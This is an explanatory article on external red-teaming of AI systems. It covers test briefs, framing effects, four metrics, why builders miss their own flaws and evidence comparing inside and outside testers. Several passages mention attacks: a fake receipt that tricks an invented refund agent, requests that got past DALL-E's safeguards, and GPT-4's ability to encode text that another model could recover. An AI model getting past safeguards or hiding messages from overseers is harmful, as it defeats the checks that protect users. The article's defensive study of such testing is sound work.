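# External red-teaming: how well it works, and how the test brief shapes what testers find

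## What a red team does and what its brief contains

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its flaws. The practice came to AI from computer security, where organisations had long let specialists try to break into their networks. Its targets now include chatbots, image generators and AI agents, which take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as writing text. Some red teams belong to the company that built the system. Others come from outside, partly because builders tend to miss flaws in their own work. Testers now include AI models as well as people, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

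Official definitions differ on what counts as a finding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team in its security glossary as a group authorised to imitate an adversary, so that the organisation sees what a successful attack would do and which defences work. The 2023 US executive order on AI, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), has a wider definition that includes discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. If a tester notices that a chatbot gives worse advice to customers who write poor English, that is a finding under the executive order but probably not under the NIST definition, since no adversary is involved. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of such tests.

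What a red team does depends on its brief, meaning everything the testers learn from the commissioner before they start. The words "red team" in a contract determine very little of it.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

Four other kinds of check overlap with red-teaming, and vendors do not always keep the names apart.

| Kind of check | Who does it | What they look for | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
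| Internal review | The builder's own staff | Errors in code, settings, documents and logs | When the reviewers have read the material |
| Penetration test | Security specialists, usually on contract | Ways through the defences of a named system | When the agreed days run out |
| Red-teaming | People or AI models playing an adversary or a difficult user | In security, how far an attacker would get; in AI, harmful or unwanted behaviour of many kinds | When the team reaches its target or runs out of time |
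| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the published rules | Any flaw the owner will pay for | When the owner stops paying |
| Audit | An outside party | Gaps between actual practice and a standard or promise | When the auditor delivers an opinion |

Internal review can catch weaknesses that hands-on testing misses. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) separates examination (reading policies, logs and settings) from testing (hands-on work with the running system). Testing can give a more accurate picture of the system's security, but it can also crash the system. It is also less likely than examination to expose weaknesses in policy and configuration, because testers, unlike attackers, have limited time and avoid techniques that disrupt the business.

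A red team is hardest to distinguish from a penetration test. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on its page *CHECK penetration testing*, defines a penetration test as a way of gaining assurance by trying to breach a system with an adversary's tools. *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, a glossary page for software testers from Ministry of Testing, compares it to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that the finance team's day-to-day bookkeeping works. On that view, a test with forty findings suggests that the company's own checks are weak, as well as giving it forty problems to fix.

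A security red team often works covertly. In the covert tests that Scarfone and colleagues describe, senior management knows about the attack but the IT staff do not. The testers normally take the most basic way in, and they stop once they have reached an agreed level of access or are one step from doing an agreed kind of damage. They don't try to list every weakness, so a short report from such a test is not evidence that the system has few. AI red teams mostly aim for a fuller list. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes their primary objective as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface".

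Bug bounties pay outsiders for each flaw they report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends them as a complement to penetration tests, because they bring continuous scrutiny from a wide range of researchers and tie payment to impact. It also recommends that audits of security and misuse center on adversarial testing instead of relying on checklists alone, so a red-team exercise can be part of an audit.

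Here, an external tester is someone who did not build the system and does not work for the organisation that did. In the guide by Scarfone and colleagues, "external" testing instead means that the attack starts outside the organisation's network, whoever carries it out. An external tester may still lack independence, which means freedom from the builder's influence over pay, selection, method and publication. For example, a consultant whom the builder chose, pays and can forbid to publish is external but has little independence.

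### A brief, line by line

Take an invented case. An online furniture shop has an AI agent that chats with customers, looks up orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds of up to £100. The shop hires four outside testers and sends them this:

> The goal is to find ways to make the agent act against the interests of the shop or its customers. The scope covers the agent and its order, address and refund tools on our test copy of the shop, but excludes the payment provider and our human staff. Under the rules of engagement, use only the twenty dummy accounts, and if you see a real customer's data, stop and phone the duty engineer. For example, in March a tester pasted in a fake receipt and got a refund for an order that never existed. Any action or disclosure that a trained clerk would have refused counts as a flaw, but rude or clumsy answers do not. You will have access to the chat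 window and a customer login, but not the source code. You have ten working days. We pay a day rate, plus £500 for each distinct flaw that we can reproduce.

Most of these lines have a counterpart in real exercises. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 cases of AI red-teaming, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and identifies thirteen dimensions along which the instructions vary.

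This brief is open because its goal gives testers an aim without naming any kinds of flaw. A targeted brief would name the kind of flaw to look for, as in "find ways to collect the same refund twice". Real instructions range from simply asking testers to make the AI behave badly, as Feffer and colleagues found, to specifying a single risk area and listing its subcategories. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks. More structured tests may have fixed domains and threat models (descriptions of who might attack and how).

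The scope sets which parts of the system and which kinds of flaw the testers may or must examine. The shop rightly includes the agent's tools. Many AI red teams focus too narrowly on the model and neglect the larger system around it, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. But the shop has put its staff off limits, so the test won't show whether a fraudster could chat with the agent first and then phone the help desk to finish the job, as a real one might well try. Using a test copy protects real customers, but the test won't cover anything in the live shop that differs from the copy.

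Rules of engagement permit some actions as well as forbidding others. Under NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry, they are set before the test starts and authorize the team to carry out defined activities without asking again. The template by Scarfone and colleagues covers much more than the shop's two sentences. It includes a list of systems testers must not touch, criteria for halting, a process for resuming, requirements for storing and destroying test data, and a signature page. The shop's brief has a rule for stopping but none for restarting, so seeing one real address on day two could leave four people idle while managers argue over whether to resume.

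The March receipt is an example that shows the testers what the shop regards as a proper finding. It also gets them thinking about refunds and forged documents before they start. According to Feffer and colleagues, some instructions contain no examples and others contain complete worked attacks.

The next part of the brief defines a flaw. "A trained clerk would have refused" is a usable standard, though two testers could still disagree about a borderline discount. The definition's second sentence excludes a class of behaviour from the test, which anyone who reads only the scope line will miss. Definitions also tend to be unfinished when testing starts. OpenAI describes a step after each campaign in which staff decide whether an example violates an existing policy or requires a new one.

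Access covers both how much the testers know and which version they attack. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* page distinguishes black-box tests, where testers know only the identity of the target, from white-box tests, where they have the source code and full documentation. Grey-box tests lie between the two, and a low-privilege login like the shop's is enough to make a test grey-box. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testing an early version shows what the model can do without safeguards, but the findings may be obsolete by launch. A version already in public use has every safeguard in place, but by then its users can reach the same flaws.

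Ten working days is generous, since the exercises in the review by Feffer and colleagues ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. The flat reward of £500 for each flaw pays more for five trivial flaws than for one grave flaw that takes a week to work out. Payment by impact would remove the incentive to favour trivial flaws, but it would lead to disputes about how much impact each flaw has.

The shop forgot to tell testers how to report their findings. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a report usually includes the exact input and output, the category of the finding, a risk level, and notes on how the tester arrived at that level.

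### Scope, priming and framing

A brief can alter what testers hand in by three routes, which people often lump together as "framing".

A brief can change the scope of a test by changing its goal. If the shop replaces its goal with "find ways to obtain other customers' addresses", the testers will find different flaws because they are doing a different job.

An example in the brief can prime testers, meaning that it makes one kind of flaw come to mind more readily. If the brief left out the forged March receipt, the testers' job would be the same, since every flaw that counted before would still count, but they might spend fewer hours on forged documents. Priming need not be a mistake on the testers' part, since an agent that fell for one forgery may fall for another.

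A brief can also present the same question in different words, which is framing in the strict sense. The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600, and to choose between two programmes. Under programme A, 200 people would be saved. Under programme B, there was a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving no one. A second group of 155 read the same story, but with the options worded differently. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would.

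A and C are the same programme, because 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. B and D are the same gamble, with an expected 200 survivors (one third of 600), as many as the certain option. Yet 72 percent of the first group chose the certain option, and only 22 percent of the second group did. Tversky and Kahneman collected these answers from students through short classroom questionnaires, and they observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Their explanation is that people often avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses. They compare changing the frame to viewing two mountains from another spot, which may make them look different but should not change which one is taller.

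The demonstration works because both versions give the same information. Most differences between briefs also change the information testers receive. One exception is the difference between "the agent sent 990 of 1,000 refunds to the right customer" and "the agent sent 10 of 1,000 refunds to the wrong customer". Testers show a framing effect if they judge the agent more harshly after reading the second sentence, but not if they look for leaked addresses and find them.

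Feffer and colleagues use "framing effect" for the influence of red-teaming instructions in general, and they say that this is an analogy. They separate properties of an instruction that change the request itself, such as the risk named, from those that change only how it is presented, such as length, examples and definitions. This division is useful, but it differs from Tversky and Kahneman's because an added example or definition usually gives the tester new information.

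A rough way to tell scope, priming and framing apart is to imagine giving two briefs to a perfectly thorough tester with unlimited time. If the tester would report different flaws under each brief, the briefs differ in scope. If the tester would report the same flaws, any difference in what real testers find is due to priming when one brief contains a hint that the other lacks, and to framing when both contain the same information.

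Scope limits, priming and framing call for different remedies. If the scope is too narrow, the commissioner can widen it or buy a second test, and should publish the scope with the results either way. To counter priming, the commissioner can give testers different examples, or none. These remedies help little against framing, which affects how people judge information they already have. The disease problem shows that wording can reverse a choice between two options, but it does not show that wording changes what a tester finds in ten days of open-ended searching.

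### Four measures

Comparing briefs or teams requires counting their results. Suppose the furniture shop has 200 stored chats and knows that 40 of them contain a flaw. A reviewer reads all 200 and reports 46 as flawed, of which 30 are. The testers attack the agent 500 times, and a judge scores 60 of those attempts as successful. They tried 5 of the 12 kinds of flaw on the shop's list.

| Measure | What it divides | Counts | Result |
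|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Flawed chats reported, by all flawed chats | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | Sound chats reported as flawed, by all sound chats | 16 of 160 | 10% |
| Attack success rate | Successful attempts, by all attempts | 60 of 500 | 12% |
| Coverage | Kinds of flaw examined at all, by all kinds on the list | 5 of 12 | 42% |

Detection and false-alarm rates should be read together, because a reviewer who reports every chat scores 100 percent on both. Even with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, 16 of the reviewer's 46 reports are wrong, or 35 percent. If only 4 of the 200 chats were flawed and the rates stayed the same, about 3 reports would be right and about 20 wrong. Calculating the detection rate also requires the true number of flaws, which nobody knows for a real system. Researchers can calculate it when they have planted the flaws themselves or know them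 from earlier work.

The attack success rate counts attempts, so 60 successes may be one trick in 60 wordings. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes automated tests as typically using three AI components: an attacker, a target and a judge. A more lenient judge raises the success rate even if the target hasn't changed. A rate of 12 percent per attempt also understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have a probability of 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 percent, of succeeding at least once.

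Coverage is only as good as the list of flaws it is measured against, and a kind of flaw tested for five minutes counts the same as one tested for five days. Coverage can also move in the opposite direction from the attack success rate. If the shop assigns all four testers to refunds in its next brief, and the agent is weak there, the success rate may well rise while coverage falls from five kinds of flaw to one.

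## Why builders miss flaws in their own systems

In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier observes that anyone, whatever their skill, can devise a cipher they cannot break themselves. He says it is hard to devise one that nobody else can break, and that the only way to prove a cipher is that strong is to let the best cryptographers attack it for years. The writer Cory Doctorow called this observation "Schneier's law" in 2004, but the idea is much older. Schneier quotes Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1864 that everyone even moderately familiar with deciphering feels sure he could construct a cipher that nobody else could solve.

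Babbage was describing overconfidence, while Schneier is more concerned that people who fail to break their own cipher treat the failure as proof that it is secure. An example with invented numbers shows how little it proves. Suppose the furniture shop thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its refund agent has a serious flaw, and the engineer who built the agent attacks it for a week and finds nothing. If he had a 95 percent chance of missing such a flaw, his week of testing raises the chance that the agent is sound from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If he had only a 40 percent chance of missing it, the chance rises to about 71 percent. This is why Schneier wants people who vouch for a system to show what they have broken.

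Some builders miss flaws because they don't know how to attack. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, on a scheme he devised at college in the early 1970s. He believed even a government agency could not crack it. Years later he found the same scheme in textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary codebreaking. Schneier points to the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the original experiments, people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic on average scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. This may explain the amateur's mistake, but not why the best cryptographers also devise ciphers they can't break.

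### Tests chosen to confirm

Another explanation, which applies to experts too, is that builders choose tests their system will pass. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in 1960 with a guessing game. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set fitted the rule. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) later analysed the game in detail.

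Most people first guess something like "numbers increasing by 2". They try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, get a yes each time, and after a few more tests they are confident. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers". Any three numbers that increase by 2 fit that rule too, so these tests could never have produced a no. Someone who tries 2, 4, 7, expecting a no, gets a yes and learns that the guess is wrong.

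Klayman and Ha call the habit a positive test strategy, meaning that people test cases they expect to have the property in question. They argue that it is not always a mistake. Wason deliberately picked a rule for which the strategy fails, and it works better with other rules. In the table, the player's guess is always "increasing by 2" and only the true rule changes.

| True rule | Testing numbers that increase by 2 | Testing numbers that do not |
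|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Always gets a yes, so cannot expose the error | 2, 4, 7 gets a yes and exposes the error |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and exposes the error | 4, 6, 2 gets a yes and exposes the error |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and exposes the error | Always gets a no, so cannot expose the error |

A player doesn't know which row applies, but can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to prove the guess wrong. Suppose that 100 of the shop's 1,000 stored chats contain a flaw, and a reviewer's theory flags 100 chats, 60 of them correctly. The theory is then wrong about 40 of the chats it flags and 40 of the 900 it doesn't. Reading a flagged chat (a positive test) has a 40 percent chance of exposing an error in the theory, while reading an unflagged one (a negative test) has a chance of about 4 percent. In general, when a theory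 flags roughly the right number of cases and a share *p* of all cases has the property, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to prove the theory wrong as a negative one. Here that is 0.9/0.1, or nine times. Positive testing is therefore the better way to catch one's own mistakes about anything that occurs in fewer than half of all cases, which Klayman and Ha think covers most of what people investigate.

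This shouldn't reassure builders much, because their theory of the system is often too narrow. The shop's engineer believes that the agent pays refunds when it sees a valid receipt. He tests this by pasting in valid receipts, and the agent pays. If the agent in fact pays for anything laid out like a receipt, the engineer is in the top row of the table, and he won't discover the fault however many valid receipts he tries. His tests can reveal only the opposite fault, where the agent refuses a valid receipt. Klayman and Ha say that the choice of test should also depend on which error does more harm. Wrongly refused customers will complain, so the shop has a further reason to look for wrongful payments, which fraudsters won't report.

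Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) found the same habit in software testing. In the two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, people with varying expertise did functional testing, which checks what a program does against its specification. They tended to test only the behavior described in the specification. Greater expertise and fuller specifications reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

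*Positive Test Bias in Software Testing Among Professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993), an earlier review of this research program, reports that testers ran about four times as many tests meant to show that the software worked as tests that challenged it. Skilled computer scientists who were given no specification made up their own and tested against it, still with a bias towards positive tests.

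In *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994) varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and the presence of errors in the program. They found positive test bias in every condition, and it was sometimes stronger when the program contained errors. In a second study, testers talked aloud as they worked, and their comments suggested that they took their ideas about what to test from the specification.

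These experiments measured which kinds of tests people ran, so the four-to-one ratio doesn't show how many flaws they missed. A tester who uses one test in five to attack the program may still find its worst flaw. The experiments are also more than thirty years old. A fuller specification helped somewhat with software at the time, but nobody can write a complete specification for an agent that accepts any sentence a customer types.

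This explanation could also apply to testers who didn't write the program. An external tester who receives the builder's specification and treats it as the list of things to check could test just as narrowly as the builder.

### Assumptions, knowledge and a stake in the result

Builders leave many of their assumptions out of the specification. In *Psychological Security Traps*, a chapter of the O'Reilly book *Beautiful Security*, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko recalls a dinner in about 1997 with an executive and a senior engineer from Microsoft, who wanted to know how he and a fellow hacker found so many flaws in the company's products. The hackers had been feeding the programs random garbage, a technique called fuzzing. The engineer said that Microsoft tested usability exhaustively but did not try to crash its products. The Word team, for example, checked that the program could open files in various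 acceptable formats, but did not try malformed files. When the hackers asked why not, the answer was, "Why would a user want to do that?" An attacker could write such a file by hand, though no word processor would produce one.

Zatko presents this as a case of people seeking confirmation, but the Microsoft testers hadn't thought of a user who wants the program to fail. If they had, they could have tested hostile files as easily as friendly ones. Designers and testers in one company can share an unwritten picture of the user for years, which leaves nobody in a position to question it. The story is one guest's memory of a dinner, which Zatko himself calls imperfect. He also says his chapter leaves out counterexamples for lack of space.

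Builders can also miss a gap because they know how the system is supposed to work. Suppose the shop's engineer designed the agent to issue a refund only after matching the order number to the customer's account. When she reads a chat in which the agent pays promptly, she assumes, without noticing, that it made the match. A stranger who reads the same chat might ask how the agent knew whose order it was. The engineer can make this mistake even if she has no false beliefs about users and isn't avoiding hard tests.

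This account is plausible, but none of the experiments above tests it. To isolate it, researchers would have to give a program to its authors and to equally skilled strangers, with the same instructions and time, and compare what each group overlooked. Until somebody does that for the kind of system in question, the account remains a reasonable guess.

Builders may also have something to lose by finding flaws. Zatko describes an intelligence analyst who wants a promotion and works from earlier reports, some of them written by her superiors. She has a reason to agree with those reports, and she may do so without realizing it. Zatko thinks he saw the result when White House staff visited the L0pht, his hacker group. The staff had been briefed that a set-up like the L0pht's was impossible without nation-state funding, but the hackers were hobbyists with almost no money.

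This evidence is also anecdotal, and the briefers may have been out of date. People clearly don't need a stake in the result to test in a biased way, since the players of Wason's game gained nothing if the rule turned out to be "increasing by 2". A stake probably does more harm after the test, when even a builder who has tested his system thoroughly can persuade himself that an odd result isn't a flaw or isn't worth delaying a launch for.

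### Language models and their own errors

Some language models behave in a way that resembles builders missing flaws in their own systems. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models questions with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui put the wrong answer either in the user's message or, in identical words, at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Models that readily corrected the user often left the same error uncorrected when it appeared to be their own.

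Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and computes it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model still reaches the right answer despite the error. On a set of trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 99.7 percent when the error came from the user and 42.7 percent when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57 percent. A score of zero means that accuracy is the same in both cases. Dividing by the accuracy on user errors allows for errors that the model couldn't have corrected in either place.

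Tsui tested models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with flawed solutions that language models had produced. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across fourteen open-source models that answer directly. Reasoning models, which have learned to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot.

The models could evidently already correct the planted errors. When Tsui added just the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent on average. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 18 percent to 80 percent, compared with 88 percent when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" raised it to about 60 percent.

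Tsui traces the failure to training data. The ordinary training sets Tsui examined consist mostly of polished answers, and the typical example contains no words or phrases that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained between 30 and 170 such words or phrases. When Tsui trained one small model further on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models, its blind spot fell by 76 percent.

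The headline figure describes planted errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as a rate for models in everyday use. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented these to the same models as the user's. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent, so attributing the errors to the user helped recover some that a model had the knowledge to catch, but most were still missed. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where it would read the work as outside material. The proposal makes sense, but the paper does not measure the blind spot directly, and Tsui's figures suggest that the gain on real errors could be modest when the same small model does the review.

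A follow-up study, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a model's failure to reject its own errors depends in large part on how they are labelled. The researchers took wrong claims from a model's recorded reasoning and presented them again, unchanged, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested twelve combinations of model and subject, with thirty cases in each. In ten combinations, at least one new label produced a statistically significant rise, of between 23 and 93 percentage points, in the share of errors the model explicitly rejected. With Llama 3.3 on mathematics, for instance, the share rose from zero to 87 percent when the claim appeared as a memory entry.

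There are two reasons for caution about these gains. First, the relabelled claim was a second copy, so some of the effect may come from repeating the claim or setting it apart. In a further experiment on one model, part of the rise came from the boundary around the claim and part from the label. Second, Chen and colleagues counted only explicit rejections. The models often reached the right answer without explicitly rejecting the wrong claim, so relabelling did more to make errors visible than to improve final answers. That still matters when a model is used as a reviewer, because a reviewer's job is to report errors. By default, the models adopted a wrong claim from outside at most 3.3 percent of the time, but a single instruction to trust it without checking removed that resistance.

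Both studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't establish how large the blind spot is in models released in 2026. The results for reasoning models suggest that it could be much smaller, but greater ability alone may not remove it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's errors are deeper and harder to fix. The mechanism is also unsettled. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), earlier methods for improving self-correction did not explain why producing a word should suppress the ability to detect an error in it.

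Models and people can both miss their own errors, but the likeness doesn't show a shared cause. Tsui's evidence concerns training data and the label on a message, and neither has an obvious counterpart in an engineer who wants to release a product on time. Tsui suggests that models inherit the gap from people's taste for polished answers, but that claim is about what people write down, not why they overlook errors. The remedies differ too. One word removed most of the models' blind spot, whereas *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) points out that warning people about their biases rarely helps. A commissioner who wants to know whether a company's engineers can test their own agent should look at evidence about engineers.

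### What insiders know

Builders also know things about their system that no outsider can learn in ten days, such as how the parts fit together, what has gone wrong before, and where they cut corners. The shop's engineers know which tool they wrote in a hurry and which check they switched off during the Christmas rush. An external tester with a customer login may need several days to work out what an engineer could tell him in a few minutes, and may never work it out. Builders may therefore be very good at guessing where a system will break, even though, as Schneier's law implies, their failure to break it proves little.

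According to Zatko, the developers of Windows NT knew that an old Microsoft method for storing passwords had a serious weakness. The method cut passwords to 14 characters, capitalised every letter, and scrambled each half of seven characters separately. For a password made of letters and digits, an attacker therefore had to search about 78 billion possibilities (36⁷) for each half, rather than about 6 × 10²¹ for all 14 characters at once. The developers adopted a stronger method that distinguished capitals from small letters, but they kept storing the weak version beside the strong one, and sending both over the network, so that older machines could still connect.

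Zatko's password-cracking tool, L0phtCrack, exploited this. It broke the weak version first, which gave the password in capitals. It then had to try at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations of capital and small letters to match the strong version. After tools like L0phtCrack helped provoke complaints from customers and the press, Microsoft eventually let its systems stop sending the weak version.

So the developers knew about the weakness. According to Zatko, they treated compatibility as a decision management had already made and gave little thought to safer ways of achieving it. They could have told any tester where to attack at the start of a test. An outside test would have demonstrated how bad the consequences were, and a demonstration is harder to ignore than a design compromise everyone was used to.

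### What an outsider changes, and what better procedure could

Teams can improve much of this without hiring anyone. Mohanani and colleagues reviewed 65 articles on bias in software engineering, published between 1990 and 2016. They report that general warnings, descriptions of a bias and even personal feedback rarely work, and that extended training can be very expensive. They favour redesigning the task so that the bias does less damage. They also found little research on remedies, so most advice about them, including what follows, rests more on reasoning than on trials.

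Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 version of Wason's game in which the experimenters, instead of answering yes or no, labeled increasing numbers DAX and everything else MED. Players tried even fewer negative tests than usual, but they did much better because they treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of that too. The shop's engineers could copy this by listing things the agent must never do, such as refunding an order that doesn't exist, and trying to make each one happen. This corrects the habit of choosing tests that confirm, and it doesn't require an outsider, who may not correct the habit at all if given only the ordinary specification.

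Fuzzing is probably the best internal remedy for unstated assumptions, because random input doesn't depend on what anyone expects users to do. It works less well when exposing a flaw takes a plausible story told over twenty messages. In those cases, an outsider with experience of fraud is likely to think of things the builders would not, if the brief allows them. Outsiders also have their own assumptions, and even teams that work separately can make the same mistakes.

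If familiarity with a design hides its gaps, the reviewer needs to be unfamiliar with it, and a colleague from another department may be. External testers also become familiar with a system over time. By the third annual test of a refund tool, the same consultant knows how it is supposed to work and may start mentally filling in missing steps, as its builders do.

Of the reasons builders miss flaws, hiring outside testers does least to address their stake in the result. A consultant who hopes for next year's contract has a stake too, so testers need to be independent as well as external. Managers can at least let someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date decide which findings to fix. In the Windows case, that might have helped more than another test, since the developers already knew about the flaw and lacked only someone willing to reopen the decision about compatibility.

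## Choosing between inside and outside testers

The fullest records for comparing inside and outside testers come from two web browsers, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Google and Mozilla both employ security staff, pay outsiders for the flaws they report, and publish enough about those reports for researchers to count them. The records on AI models are much less complete and consist mostly of findings that developers chose to describe.

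### Staff and bounty hunters

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox bug bounties. Bounty hunters found 28 percent of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24 percent of those in Firefox's. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each.

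SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports how the study compared bounty costs with salaries. Chrome's programme cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while one developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in Chrome's stable releases, the versions most people use. Its most prolific internal researcher found 263 flaws. So for about the price of one employee, Google got 41 percent more flaws than that researcher found, and presumably many more than a typical employee would find.

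Bounty programs cost little partly because outside testers, unlike employees, earn nothing in a week when they find nothing. Finifter and colleagues report that bounty hunting usually pays less than a full-time job, and that the typical recipient had collected only one reward. The cost figures also appear to cover only the rewards, not the time Google's staff spent reading the reports and fixing the flaws.

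The furniture shop can't count on prices like these. Finifter and colleagues conclude that bounties work better for higher-profile software, and few skilled outsiders will spend their free time testing a refund agent. Companies also sometimes hire their best outside testers, as Google and Mozilla had each done with at least three of their regular bounty hunters.

Even cheap outside testers would add little if staff were about to find the same flaws. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, checked whether outsiders and staff report the same kinds of flaw. They collected 25,358 security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox, covering more than a decade. Outsiders sent 48 percent of the Chromium reports and 30 percent of the Firefox reports.

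Insiders and outsiders reported different kinds of flaws. Atefi and colleagues compared the two groups' reports by type of error, severity, component, programming language and release. The groups differed significantly on all five in a chi-squared test, which checks whether counts differ by more than chance would produce if both groups drew from the same mix. In Chromium, insiders most often reported errors in which the program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, while outsiders most often reported errors in which it uses memory it has already given up. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the first kind of error, but insiders most often found flaws in part of the JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and outsiders in the code that represents the page itself.

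With thousands of reports, a chi-squared test can detect differences too small to matter, so the size of a difference is more useful to a commissioner than its statistical significance. One of the larger differences was in where the flaws were. Atefi and colleagues also identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited, which allows a three-way comparison.

| Share affecting stable releases | Internal reports | External reports | Exploited flaws |
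|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 50% | 79% | 100% |
| Firefox | 46% | 58% | 89% |

On this measure, the outsiders' reports resemble the attackers' choices more closely than the insiders' do. This is partly because staff work on development versions, which attackers have little reason to target, and the flaws they remove there never reach a stable release. However, the Firefox component that attackers exploited most was relatively rare among outside reports, though 18 flaws are too few to support much of a conclusion.

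The data also don't establish that staff would have missed what outsiders found. Atefi and colleagues found that the share of known flaws independently reported by a second person ranged from 4 percent for Chromium's development releases to 12 percent for Firefox's. These low figures suggest that testers don't often duplicate each other's work, but they may understate the overlap, because a fix ends the chance of a second report and developers fixed a fifth of the flaws within five days. The internal reports also include the output of automated tools, so automation may explain some of the difference between internal and external reports.

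For *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 software testers and hackers. Both groups described a similar process for finding flaws but got different results, which the researchers attribute mostly to breadth of experience. A hacker who has attacked forty products, for example, may recognise a mistake that a tester with six years on one product has never met.

Interviews record what people say about their work, so they can't establish how many more flaws testers find because of broad experience. But if the explanation is right, what a tester has seen before matters more than who employs her. The shop could get some of the benefit by hiring an engineer who has worked on fraud at three banks, and would get less from an outside consultant who has only tested furniture shops.

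### What outsiders added to tests of AI models

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues describe some of what those testers found. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, noticed that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of DALL-E found a category of requests that got past its safeguards against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in certain formats, so OpenAI studied whether one model could conceal text that another could recover.

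The voice imitation is the most instructive of these because it happened unintentionally and didn't require an adversary. Someone had to notice that it was odd and worth reporting. OpenAI then built safeguards and automated checks for it. OpenAI also used the recordings, which contained many voices and accents, to check how well the model served different speakers. A small internal team might have been just as attentive but lacked that range of accents.

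Outsiders also bring expertise that a developer may not employ. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. A tester who can't tell a workable protocol from one that only looks plausible can't judge whether the model's answer is dangerous. Ahmad and colleagues expect the need for such expertise to grow, because judging the risk of a more capable model's answers takes more knowledge.

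All these cases come from a developer's account of why outside testing is valuable. Ahmad and colleagues offer them as examples, not as findings from a comparison with OpenAI's internal red team. The cases support the claim that outsiders found problems worth fixing, but they don't show whether insiders would have found the same problems a month later, or how much outside testing produced nothing new.

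The inside and outside work also overlapped by design. OpenAI says its internal teams set the first testing priorities, since they know what the model can do, and external testers then refine or widen them. When an outsider finds a flaw in an area staff had already marked as risky, both deserve some credit. A flaw found outside those areas is better evidence that the outsider added something, so a commissioner should keep the original list of priorities to compare with the findings.

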